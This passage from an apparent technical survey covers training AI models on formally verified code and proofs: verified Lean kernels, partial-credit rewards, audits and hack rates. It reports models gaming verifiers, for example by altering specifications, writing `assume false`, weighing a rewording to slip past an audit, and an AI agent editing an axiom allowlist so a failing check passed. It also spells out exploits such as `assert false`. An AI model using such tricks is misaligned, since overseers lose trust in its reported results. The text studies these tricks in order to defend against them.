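Even if the metaprogrammer wins the bet, that should reassure a trainer only a little, because the bet is about a famous result that many experts examine, whereas a training run may produce 200,000 submissions that nobody discusses. For training, the most useful part of the metaprogrammer's case is the checking that software can do. A scorer could print each accepted definition, read it back in, and set aside any submission that fails this check. The check might flag some legitimate proofs, so each failure should be inspected before it affects the reward.

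Both sides want AI companies to keep training models on formal proofs, but more carefully. They worry that a model trained to get past both Lean and the software that monitors it would also be good at deceiving people.

### Proving the checker correct

A proof that the kernel is correct could remove a whole class of flaws, while testing finds them one at a time. Several projects now aim to produce such a proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the work as of mid-October. Lean 4.35.0 has a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it runs four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. This mode also uses a version of the official kernel with stricter memory management, which stops when it detects corrupted memory that might otherwise have led to a wrong verdict.

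Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is itself written in Lean and has a complete proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which types stand for sets and every proved statement is true. A proof of a false statement would have to be an element of the empty set, so con-leche can never accept one. The verified kernel is still fast, executing about 69% as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib and checking the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

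The guarantee assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, since any consistency proof must assume something at least as strong as what it proves. It is also partly circular, because the official kernel checked the consistency proof. A kernel bug could in principle have hidden an error in that proof, though the proof would have had to trigger the bug, probably by accident. Checking the proof with nanoda as well would reduce this risk.

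Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime are a more practical concern, since con-leche depends on both. The August counter overflow was one such bug. To guard against them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and proved with Aeneas that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. If a bug in Lean's runtime let a false proof past con-leche, Rust's runtime would be very unlikely to have the same bug, so de Moura recommends running both checkers.

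When the Collatz file appeared, Carneiro's proof about lean4lean did not yet cover the data types involved. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part from it. De Moura notes that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the verification to be complete within a few months. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, verifying it would also test the official design, which con-leche does not do.

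The correctness proof for Candle, the checker that Kumar co-wrote, extends to the machine code that the processor runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The proof for con-leche covers only the source code. But Candle checks proofs in higher-order logic, which is simpler than Lean's logic, and it can't check Lean proofs. A trainer who wanted to use it would have to rewrite the tasks in higher-order logic, and would probably have to start with a model that knows that logic less well than Lean's.

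A trainer who uses Lean can add the con-leche and con-ron kernels to the final check with little extra computation, because the files in a coding task are small. Rechecking is a bigger problem for huge mathematical projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. The extra kernels would not have helped with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, though, because its unfinished theorems never reached a kernel.

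## Turning the checker's verdict into a reward

Even a checker without bugs only accepts or rejects each submission. Early in training it rejects nearly all of them, and the rejections don't show which programs came closest to a proof. Researchers have found several ways to get more information from failed attempts, but some of them bring back the kind of gaming that proofs were meant to prevent.

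### When every attempt fails

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method described in the first section, gives each answer the advantage $(r_i - \mu)/(\sigma + \epsilon)$. If all eight programs fail, every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the task then contributes nothing to the update, although a model most needs to learn from the tasks it cannot yet solve.

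*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, it is

$$s(p; G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

which is roughly $Gp$ when $p$ is small. For groups of eight:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the group teaches anything |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
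| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance at different points in training. A weaker model fails more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that these failures limited the model's improvement.

One common remedy, described by Tan, is dynamic sampling, where the trainer keeps only the groups with mixed results. This avoids wasting updates but doesn't help with tasks the model never solves. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists other remedies, such as ranking the failed answers, correcting them with a known solution, or using outside guidance.

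Cai and colleagues used guidance from a teacher. They let a model try each mathematics problem up to 256 times, then showed it the teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain depends on a teacher who can already solve the problems, and a trainer may not have one for verified code.

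### Credit for code that merely builds

A remedy that takes fewer resources is to reward the steps on the way to a correct program. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) does this for Python code checked by tests. A program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. A program that prints "hello" and stops therefore earns 0.6 on every task.

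Tan's reward for Dafny code that compiled but did not verify was only 0.1, yet some of the model's answers drifted towards templates that did just that. The advantage formula helps explain why such a small reward could matter. Suppose one program in a group of eight compiles and earns 0.1, and the other seven earn 0. The average is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the program that compiles has an advantage of about 2.65. It would have the same advantage if it had earned 1 for a full proof, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward.

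The effect of a partial reward changes once one attempt verifies. If one program earns 1, another earns 0.1 and six earn 0, their advantages are about 2.63, −0.11 and −0.42, so the update mildly discourages the program that only compiles. A small partial reward is therefore harmless in groups that contain a proof, but it has its full effect in groups without one, which are almost all groups on hard tasks.

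### Counting the obligations a program proves

Ma and colleagues give partial credit based on the share of proof obligations that the verifier can prove, since a verifier that rejects a program also reports which ones it could not prove. The model works as an agent with up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, read the error messages, and execute the program on an input. It can also submit any number of times, and only the best submission counts.

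They sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of the functions a program calls, safety conditions such as staying within an array's bounds, loop invariants, and termination. Let $N_c$ be the number of obligations in category $c$ and $e_c$ the number of failures that the verifier reports there. The obligation ratio is a weighted average over the categories that the task contains:

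$$\Omega = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{c \in T} w_c \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{e_c}{N_c}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of those categories, $w_c$ is the weight of category $c$, and $W$ is the sum of the weights in $T$.

When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. The weights matter because some obligations are much easier to prove than others. Ma and colleagues found that with equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one with its postcondition proved for a simple case.

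The counts $N_c$ are fixed for each task before the episode starts, when the software verifies the specification with the implementation removed and records how many obligations of each kind remain open. If it counted the obligations in each submission instead, a model that had proved four of five could add 95 loop invariants whose condition is just `true`. The verifier would accept them all, raising the share of proved obligations from 80% to 99% without any progress. With fixed counts, the extra invariants add no reward. A program that doesn't compile gets a ratio of 0, because it would otherwise have no reported failures and get a perfect ratio.

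The score then combines this ratio with an integrity audit:

$$s = \Omega \;-\; 1\cdot[\text{specification altered}] \;-\; 3\cdot[\text{obligation assumed}] \;+\; 2\cdot[\text{verified honestly}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first check compares the parsed clauses of the submitted specification with the originals, so reformatting passes but a weaker postcondition fails. The second searches for the escape hatches described earlier, such as unchecked assumptions, and ignores any that the task's author wrote. A submission earns the bonus only if the verifier accepts it and it passes both checks.

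Take a task with three postconditions and two safety obligations, and a program that fails one postcondition. Two thirds of the postconditions and all the safety obligations hold, so

$$\Omega = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 1}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.78$$

The possible outcomes compare as follows:

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Proves everything | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Leaves one postcondition unproved | 0.78 |
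| Passes the verifier after altering the specification | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Never submits | −1.5 |
| Passes the verifier by assuming its goal | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Ma and colleagues added the penalty for not submitting because, without it, models began to stop submitting within the first twenty training steps. They describe not submitting as scoring higher than any dishonest attempt, but this is true only of attempts that assume a goal instead of proving it. A submission that alters the specification scores between −1 and 0. If every other episode in its group ended without a submission, the altered one would have the highest score and the update would reinforce it.

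They also tried two more elaborate ways of assigning the reward. One gave credit for individual turns, but an unproductive extra turn earned a small positive reward, so the model learned to pad its episodes. The other trained a second network to predict the reward, but that network learned the large penalties and did not learn the finer differences in the obligation ratio. The training reward rose while the share of held-out programs that verified fell.

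### Hidden probes

The specification does not state the intermediate facts that a proof needs, so the basic ratio gives no credit for finding them. Ma and colleagues use a reference proof to give this credit in the easier task of annotation repair, where the model receives correct code and writes only the proof annotations. For example, if a method reports whether a key occurs exactly once in an array, one useful invariant is that a counter equals the number of occurrences seen so far. The software inserts such a statement, which the model never sees, into the model's program as an assertion, and the verifier checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it.

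The way the software inserts the probe affects whether the probe passes. If the software added the statement as another loop invariant, the verifier would assume it at the start of each iteration while checking that the iteration preserves it, and that assumption would make the probe easier to prove. In a trial with deliberately empty annotations, most probes inserted this way passed. Only about a third as many passed when they were inserted as separate assertions.

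The software also discards any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations. On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, this removes about two thirds of the probes and leaves most tasks with none. Tasks in which the model also writes the code never have probes, because they come without a reference implementation or proof.

### What the graded reward achieved

Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on DafnyBench and compared four versions on programs kept out of training. The binary reward was 1 for an honestly verified program and 0 for everything else.

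| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On code generation, the two rewards differ by about 28 programs out of 124, which is too large a gap to dismiss as noise, even in a test this small. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its result on those same 124 programs, so the scores of all the trained versions are somewhat inflated. The poor result for imitation is less surprising given that the model learned from finished answers but was tested with many turns to repair unfinished ones.

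The researchers attribute the large gap on code generation to groups in which every attempt fails, where the binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both kinds of task, yet the graded reward helped much more with code generation. The binary reward also omitted the penalties for cheating, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

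Part of the 93.5% comes from a specialist model that the researchers first trained to repair proof annotations and then froze. It rewrote the annotations in every submission, and each episode was scored on the better of the two versions, so a bad rewrite could not lower the score. Without this specialist, the best result was 88.7%. The binary run also had a specialist, trained with the binary reward, and the two specialists were almost equally good at repair. The gap between the two runs therefore comes mainly from how the main model learned to write code.

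SWE-Proof is a better test of whether partial credit helps when success is rare. Each of its 500 tasks is to produce a small verified program with the behaviour required by a bug fix from a real Python project. On annotation repair, the untrained model verified 3.1% of the held-out tasks, so nearly all of the early training signal came from partial proofs. Training raised the rate to 68.8% on annotation repair and from 56.3% to 100% on code generation. With the same reward, smaller models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters never got above 3.4% on annotation repair, even though the researchers trained the largest of them for 120 steps. Partial credit can show a model which attempts are better, but the model still has to reach a complete proof at some point.

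The skills carried over to a verifier the model had not trained with. After training only on Dafny, it verified 36.6% of 93 code generation tasks in Verus, up from 17.2% before training. The gain on annotation repair, from 9.5% to 13.1%, could easily be chance. The model improved on the Verus code generation tasks despite serious trouble with the format, as 70% of its turns contained no action the software could execute, a higher share than before training.

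### How often the models tried to cheat

The paper's appendices partly measure this by tracking the share of submissions that failed the audit. At the start of training on DafnyBench, the share was between 10% and 45%, depending on the model's size. It fell in every run, to near zero for the largest model, and ended at 0.4% on SWE-Proof code generation.

These figures include accidents. In one published episode, a model pasted its own reasoning into the program file, and the audit rejected the result because the method's signature was no longer intact. In another, the model submitted an almost empty file. The verifier reported success because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit reduced the reward from a possible 3 to −0.6. The figures also omit any trick the audit doesn't detect, such as exploiting a weak specification.

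In one episode, the model took a deliberate shortcut. The task required a method to return a whole number whose square lies strictly between $x$ and $y$, whenever $y$ exceeds $x$ by more than 2. No such number exists when $x$ is 4 and $y$ is 8. The model worked this out, wrote `assume false`, and explained in a comment that the specification was impossible to satisfy. Dafny then accepted everything. The model had also left out one of the task's methods, so both penalties applied and it scored −3. On the next turn, it considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

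The penalty was right, but the trainer should not have set the task. No honest solution could have earned the bonus, so the model could raise its score only by finding an assumption that the audit missed. The search for contradictions described earlier can find such specifications before training.

### Where the obligation ratio goes wrong

The published episodes also show that a wrong program can receive a higher ratio than a correct one. One task was to find the first two positions in an unsorted array whose values add up to a target. The model's first program moved two pointers inwards from the ends, a method that works only on sorted arrays. Dafny could not prove the program's loop invariants but reported no errors in the postconditions, so the program received a ratio of 1.0. The model later wrote a correct program with no invariants, but Dafny could not prove its postconditions, and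 the program received 0.67.

This happened because a verifier checks each part of a program on the assumption that the other annotations hold. Under one invariant, the left pointer is always to the left of the right one, but the loop ends only when it no longer is. After the loop, Dafny therefore had two contradictory facts, from which it could prove anything. Dafny did report the false invariant as a failure, but the fixed counts came from a specification without loops, so that failure did not lower the score. In this episode, the specialist added the missing invariants to the correct program and its score rose to 3. Without those additions, the update would have favoured the wrong program.

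A failed assertion has the same effect. In the task with the key that must occur exactly once, the model's ratio rose from 0.67 to 1.0 when the model added an assertion that Dafny could not prove, because Dafny assumed the assertion was true when it checked the postcondition. In one episode this was real progress, and the model proved the assertion on the next turn. In another, the ratio reached 1.0 on the second turn and was still 1.0 after 21 turns, when the model had used up its budget on variations of the same assertion.

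A model could presumably exploit this by starting every function with `assert false`. Dafny would report one failed assertion and no errors in the code after it. The audit would miss this because it searches for assumptions, which the verifier accepts without proof, not failed assertions. Ma and colleagues do not report this happening, and such a program would earn at most 1, far less than a full proof. It could still have the highest score in a group without a full proof.

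A trainer can close this gap with some extra computation. The scorer deletes every annotation that the verifier could not prove, runs the verifier again, and repeats until all the remaining annotations hold. Then it counts the proved obligations. In the two-pointer program, the scorer would delete the false invariants that had let the postconditions pass, and it would delete `assert false` before that could raise the score.

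### Letting a model write its own tasks

Choosing tasks of the right difficulty is another way to avoid groups that always fail. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with two copies of a model. One copy, the proposer, writes specifications in Verus, and the other, the solver, makes ten attempts to write a verified program for each. The solver then trains on its verified programs, at most one per specification. Its success rate on each specification determines a difficulty label, from "easy" for at least 80% to "impossible" for zero. Given twelve labelled specifications, the proposer writes a new one at a requested difficulty.

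The solver learns by imitating its own successes, a method called rejection fine-tuning. Wilf and colleagues preferred this to GRPO because Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, and GRPO would then make the model less likely to write them. Rejection fine-tuning leaves correct but unproved programs out of the training data. This removes the penalty described earlier, but the solver also learns nothing from its failures.

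The table gives the share of problems that a 3-billion-parameter solver verified in one attempt. The proposer started from the specifications in Dafny2Verus, so only the other two columns measure performance on unfamiliar problems.

| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting specifications only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Full method | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Without difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
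| Without verifying solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

When the solver trained on all its programs, verified or not, the thousands of new specifications brought almost no benefit over the original ones. The verifier therefore accounts for most of the gain. The difficulty labels contributed less, partly because the proposer had poor control over difficulty. The solver's average success rate was 55% on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard. The "up to 9.6x" improvement claimed in the abstract comes from a comparison in which the rival method trained on only 78 problems and did worse than a model without training.

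Wilf and colleagues describe the verifier's signal as "non-exploitable", which is too strong. Their filter checks that a proposed specification is well formed (fewer than half were), but not that it requires anything useful, so a program that exploits a weak specification enters the training data as a success. They illustrate their method with a sorting function whose postcondition, as they describe it, requires only that the result be sorted, not that it contain the same elements as the input.

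This doesn't directly affect the benchmark results, because people wrote the original problems behind those specifications. The proposer also earns no reward, so nothing pushes it towards empty specifications. That would change if a trainer rewarded it for tasks the solver can do. The "impossible" label has a similar problem, because it doesn't distinguish hard specifications from contradictory ones. A quarter of the requests to the proposer ask for more specifications with this label.

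### Learning from counterexamples

A third approach gives the model more information after a failure. In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to repair Verus proofs by first describing a concrete case in which the proof fails. For example, one program computes the largest profit from buying and selling once in a series of prices. Its faulty invariant required the best profit found so far to be at least as large as any profit in the whole series. The model offered the prices 5, 3 and 7 as a counterexample. Before the loop begins, the best profit found is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 earns 2. The invariant should cover only the prices already processed.

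The reward for a response is

$$R = S\,\bigl[\,G\,(R_{\text{pass}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{dep}}) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{format}}\,\bigr]$$

where $R_{\text{pass}}$ is 1 if Verus accepts the proof, $R_{\text{format}}$ gives some credit for including a counterexample in the required form, and $G$ reduces the main reward if that part is missing. The safety gate $S$ is 0 if the model changed the program or its specification, which wipes out the whole reward. $R_{\text{dep}}$ is partial credit for invariants that resemble those in a reference proof, and it is higher if they appear in a logical order, such as the limits on an index before the statements that use the index.

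On 471 problems, the model repaired 50.5% of proofs before reinforcement learning, 53.7% after training with a binary reward and 61.6% after training with the full reward. A model trained to reason in ordinary prose instead of counterexamples repaired 39.3%. Training on examples of the counterexample format, before any reinforcement learning, thus added 11.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 11.1 added by reinforcement learning with the full reward.

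Nobody checks whether the counterexamples are valid, so a model could earn the format credit with an invented trace. Sun and colleagues tested whether the counterexamples were useful by giving them to other models along with 118 proofs that earlier attempts had failed to repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 39.0% of the proofs with these counterexamples and 31.4% with diagnoses from the model that reasoned in prose, which is some evidence that the counterexamples contain real information.

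The partial credit for invariants is easier to game than the obligation ratio, because an invariant counts as a match if its symbols overlap enough with the reference. The paper's introductory example has a bug in which `high <= i` should be `high < i`. The two versions share nearly all their symbols, so the wrong one would almost certainly earn the same credit. A model that has learned what reference invariants usually look like could earn this credit without proving anything.

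### When partial credit becomes the goal

A large bonus for complete proofs protects against this only in groups that contain one. In all other groups, GRPO rescales the remaining score differences, so the attempt with the best partial score is still strongly reinforced. Partial credit is therefore safe on a hard task only if a higher score means that the program is closer to a proof.

A trainer can test this before training by scoring programs known to be bad. These should include an empty body, a constant result, a false loop invariant, an assertion of `false` and a wrong program with many trivial annotations. None should score higher than an honest attempt that leaves a few obligations unproved. The two-pointer program would have failed this test.

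The average reward and the share of verified programs should be plotted separately during training. In the runs by Ma and colleagues, the two rose together, which suggests that the higher reward did not come from partial credit alone. The same comparison works for individual tasks. If the partial score on a task keeps rising over many updates but no attempt verifies, someone should read the highest-scoring programs before the model trains on that task again.

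## Judging what a verified result shows

A training run often produces a single figure, such as the 93.5% of programs that Ma and colleagues' model verified. A software project may produce a program labelled "verified". Anyone who uses either result has to find out what "verified" covers.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions for this in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, many of them with Lean code. The questions are:

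1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The four questions work equally well for verified programs. Because people run programs, there is also a fifth question, which is whether the program that runs is the same one as in the proof.

### Does the statement match the claim?

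Buzzard's example is a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N} \;\; \bigl( n \ge 3 \rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n \bigr)$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ with $n = 3$ is a counterexample. The definition still compiles, because Lean only checks that it is a well-formed statement, but a proof of it would not.

People notice that mistake as soon as they ask for a proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. The code may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. About 290 of OpenAI's results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960,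 but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

Counting accepted theorems can mislead in the same way. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) examines a project that aims to multiply large integers faster than the best known methods. Five of the project's ten parts were marked "proved", but only three of these established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, an AI model wrote 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none advanced the proof of the target.

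The longer a statement is, the harder it is to check by reading. The median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, the benchmark based on real bug fixes. Some statements in mathematics are far harder to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the important definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

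A verified proof of a famous theorem is reasonable evidence that the theorem was formalized correctly, since a garbled version would probably be false. This reasoning works poorly for a training task, because a weak specification is easier to prove than a strong one, so a successful proof is partly evidence that the specification is weak.

A better approach is to test the statements, as Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues did in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). They restated the expert-reviewed Verus specifications of 1,007 Rust programs for use in Lean, then ran the new versions on the benchmark's tests, which include wrong outputs. This validated 658 of them. The rest depended on review, mostly by an AI agent, which reviewed only a sample of 40 from two groups with a total of 178 specifications. The reviews found no faults, but the other 138 specifications in those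 groups were apparently neither tested nor individually reviewed.

### Does everything build and recheck?

Compiling the code can take a lot of computing resources. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile the 13 million lines in a sandbox on his own machine, which quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled. A typical verified program is much smaller, so its recipient can reasonably be expected to compile it.

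Old code may also stop compiling. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's check of its own 26 Lean files, using Buzzard's questions. Two files no longer compiled under the current version of Lean, and only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions named the version to use. The check also found 13 places where the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

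Naming the version solves the first problem, but it can leave the recipient using a kernel with an old bug. The recipient should therefore build the code with the original version and, where the file formats still match, recheck the exported proof with current kernels. The website ran all the kernels that now come with Lean, and each accepted all 26 files. Breitner (2026), who created the formally verified kernel con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people used the kernel to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November 2026.

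The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Rechecking a proof with several kernels answers part of this objection, since the recipient no longer depends on the author's word or on one piece of software. Somebody still has to understand the statement that was proved, and rechecking does not help with that.

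### Axioms and hidden assumptions

Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. The recipient should ask for this list for each theorem separately, because Lean's project-wide check prints one combined list that includes the axioms of Lean's own basic library. When Artificial Wasteland ran that check on a project whose only theorem used no axioms, the check still printed three.

The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even if its file does not. Eight of the site's theorems began to depend on the axiom `Classical.choice` when Lean 4.36.0 started producing a different proof of a basic fact about numbers. The axiom is standard and the theorems' meaning did not change, but the site's promise that they didn't use it was no longer true.

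A theorem can also depend on an unproved assumption when Lean's list of its axioms is clean. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that had not yet proved one of the results it needed. The team made that result an explicit hypothesis, so the theorem took the form "if this holds, then the conclusion follows". Lean doesn't list hypotheses as axioms, so readers can find them only by reading the theorem. An extra precondition in a program's specification is likewise an assumption that the list doesn't show.

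The project also kept a list of the axioms it expected for each important theorem, and its software rejected any change that departed from it. An AI agent repairing a failed check added the placeholder for unfinished proofs to the list, so the check passed. Another audit caught this 14 minutes later, and the project recorded no other case. The recipient should still compare the axioms with their own list instead of the one that came with the code.

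Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, combined several such checks and applied them to the published outputs of three AI theorem provers. Their software has four parts:

- an inspection of the axioms behind each finished proof
- a search for banned tactics
- a search for counterexamples, which tries to prove the negation of the statement
- a score for how well the formal statement matches the informal problem

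They inspected the axioms of 635 proofs of problems from the miniF2F mathematics benchmark, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None had a gap, and the only unusual axioms were those that express trust in Lean's compiler. Under a stricter rule that also excluded those axioms, all the DeepSeek proofs passed, but 11 of the Kimina proofs failed because they used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code. DeepSeek had originally released 439 solutions, so the missing one is probably the proof that relied on Lean's front-end bug.

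However, the matching score flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek test problems as misaligned with their informal versions. The score comes from a model that compares the meaning of sentences, which is a crude way to judge mathematics. Its overall rate was within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found by hand, but the two methods may have flagged different problems.

The files released as miniF2F proofs for the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the problem statements, with placeholders instead of proofs. The prover may well have solved the problems, but nobody can confirm its score from those files.

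### The hack rate

These audits all compare the original verdict with a stricter one. The hack rate puts this into a number:

$$h = \frac{\text{accepted results that fail a stricter check}}{\text{all accepted results}}$$

A hack rate is hard to interpret unless its author names the check. Using the strict axiom rule as the check gives a hack rate of 11/197 (5.6%) for the Kimina proofs and 0 for the DeepSeek proofs. Using the matching score gives 15.2% for DeepSeek's test problems.

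Calling a result a "hack" can also be unfair, because `native_decide` is an ordinary feature of Lean and a misaligned statement is the fault of whoever wrote the benchmark. The rate counts results that should not have passed, whatever the reason. Tan's narrower version, described earlier, counted only altered specifications and forbidden commands, so it missed the program `result := 0`, which withheld tests would have caught.

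A rising hack rate doesn't always mean that a model is getting worse. Let $p$ be the share of all attempts that the original checker accepts. The share that would also pass the stricter check is

$$c = p\,(1-h)$$

Suppose a training run goes through these three stages:

| Stage | Accepted, $p$ | Hack rate, $h$ | Also pass the stricter check, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| Middle | 60% | 30% | 42% |
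| Late | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Between the early and middle stages the hack rate triples, yet the model produces many more good programs. Between the middle and late stages, the reward still rises while the number of good programs falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reserves the term "reward hacking" for this second situation and derives the condition for it. Differentiating $c$ with respect to training time gives

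$$c' = (1-h)\,p' - p\,h'$$

so $c$ falls when $p\,h'$ is larger than $(1-h)\,p'$. The loss from the growing share of hacks then outweighs the gain from the higher acceptance rate. A trainer who plots only $p$ cannot see this, and one who plots only $h$ might stop a run that is still improving.

The stricter check should cover either every accepted result or a random sample. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran the axiom query on every accepted proof from three provers, not only those with suspicious wording. If checking every result is impractical, a random sample can bound the hack rate. If none of $n$ randomly chosen results fails, the true rate is probably below about $3/n$, by the same arithmetic as for random tests. A hack rate of 3% is therefore still consistent with a clean sample of 100.

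### Is the verified program the one that runs?

A proof can pass all these checks and still cover only part of the software. This happened with lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

On its own, that theorem also holds for two functions that return their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that the output is smaller. But lean-zip's proofs also cover other parts of the compression method, and its code held up under extensive testing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, so that Claude would not know the code had proofs and give up. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically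 varied inputs to look for crashes. About 105 million runs over some 19 hours revealed no memory faults in lean-zip's own code.

Claude found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the ZIP archive reader, for which nobody had written any theorems. The reader used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

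The other was the memory error in Lean's runtime mentioned earlier. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes. If $n$ was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could write far past the end of the reserved space. The error affected every version of Lean up to that time.

The post compares this with an earlier study of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Researchers found no bugs in its proved optimisation steps, but some in its unproved front end. The lean-zip result is weaker evidence for proofs than it first seems, because the fuzzing mainly tested for memory faults and crashes, and Lean already prevents most memory faults in ordinary code, even without a proof. The fuzzing would have been a better test of the proofs if it had also compared lean-zip's output with that of an established library.

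The gap can be even wider when the verified program is only a model of the software. Ma and colleagues tested this with their SWE-Proof tasks. The agent now had to deliver a patch for the Python project as well as the small verified program. The verifier checked only the small program, and no proof connected that program to the patch. The project's own tests, which the agent never saw, checked the patch.

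In one run, the agent had help from the frozen proof specialist described in the previous section. In the other, it worked alone. The researchers evaluated each run eight times on 109 issues that they had kept out of training:

| Run | Measure | Before training | Best evaluation | Chance of such a trend if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With specialist | Issues resolved | 59.6% | 72.5% | 0.08% |
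| With specialist | Small program verified | 76.1% | 88.1% | 0.6% |
| Without specialist | Issues resolved | 62.4% | 68.8% | 67% |
| Without specialist | Small program verified | 84.4% | 89.9% | 15% |

With the specialist, the verification rate and the resolved rate both clearly rose. Without it, the verification rate rose somewhat, though this could be chance, and the resolved rate showed no real trend. In the last evaluation of the run without the specialist, the verification rate reached its highest point, 89.9%, while the agent resolved 63.3% of the issues, about as many as before training. So for at least 29 of the 109 issues, the agent had a verified program but no patch that passed the project's tests.

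The experiment can't establish that the specialist made proving useful for fixing bugs. Each evaluation has a standard error of about four points, so the two runs' best resolved rates, 72.5% and 68.8%, are too close to tell which run did better. The reward also included the results of the project's tests, with a larger bonus for fixing an issue than for completing a proof. Training on the tests alone might have produced the same improvement, and the researchers did not report such a run.

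A safer method is to prove something about the code itself. Serbanuta and colleagues used Aeneas to translate each Rust program into Lean and proved the theorems about the translation. The translator could still introduce errors, so they also ran the translated programs and compared their results with the originals'. The two agreed on all 19,555 test cases, but these came from only 105 of the 1,007 problems. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, made the same comparison for every program they used and kept only the 2,045 of 2,356 attempted programs that passed every stage.

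### How much ordinary code can proofs reach?

An experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues in early 2026 had discouraging results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for the 189 tasks in Verina. For each program that passed the tests, it then had 50 attempts to prove the program correct and, if those failed, 50 attempts to prove it wrong.

| Outcome | Programs | Share |
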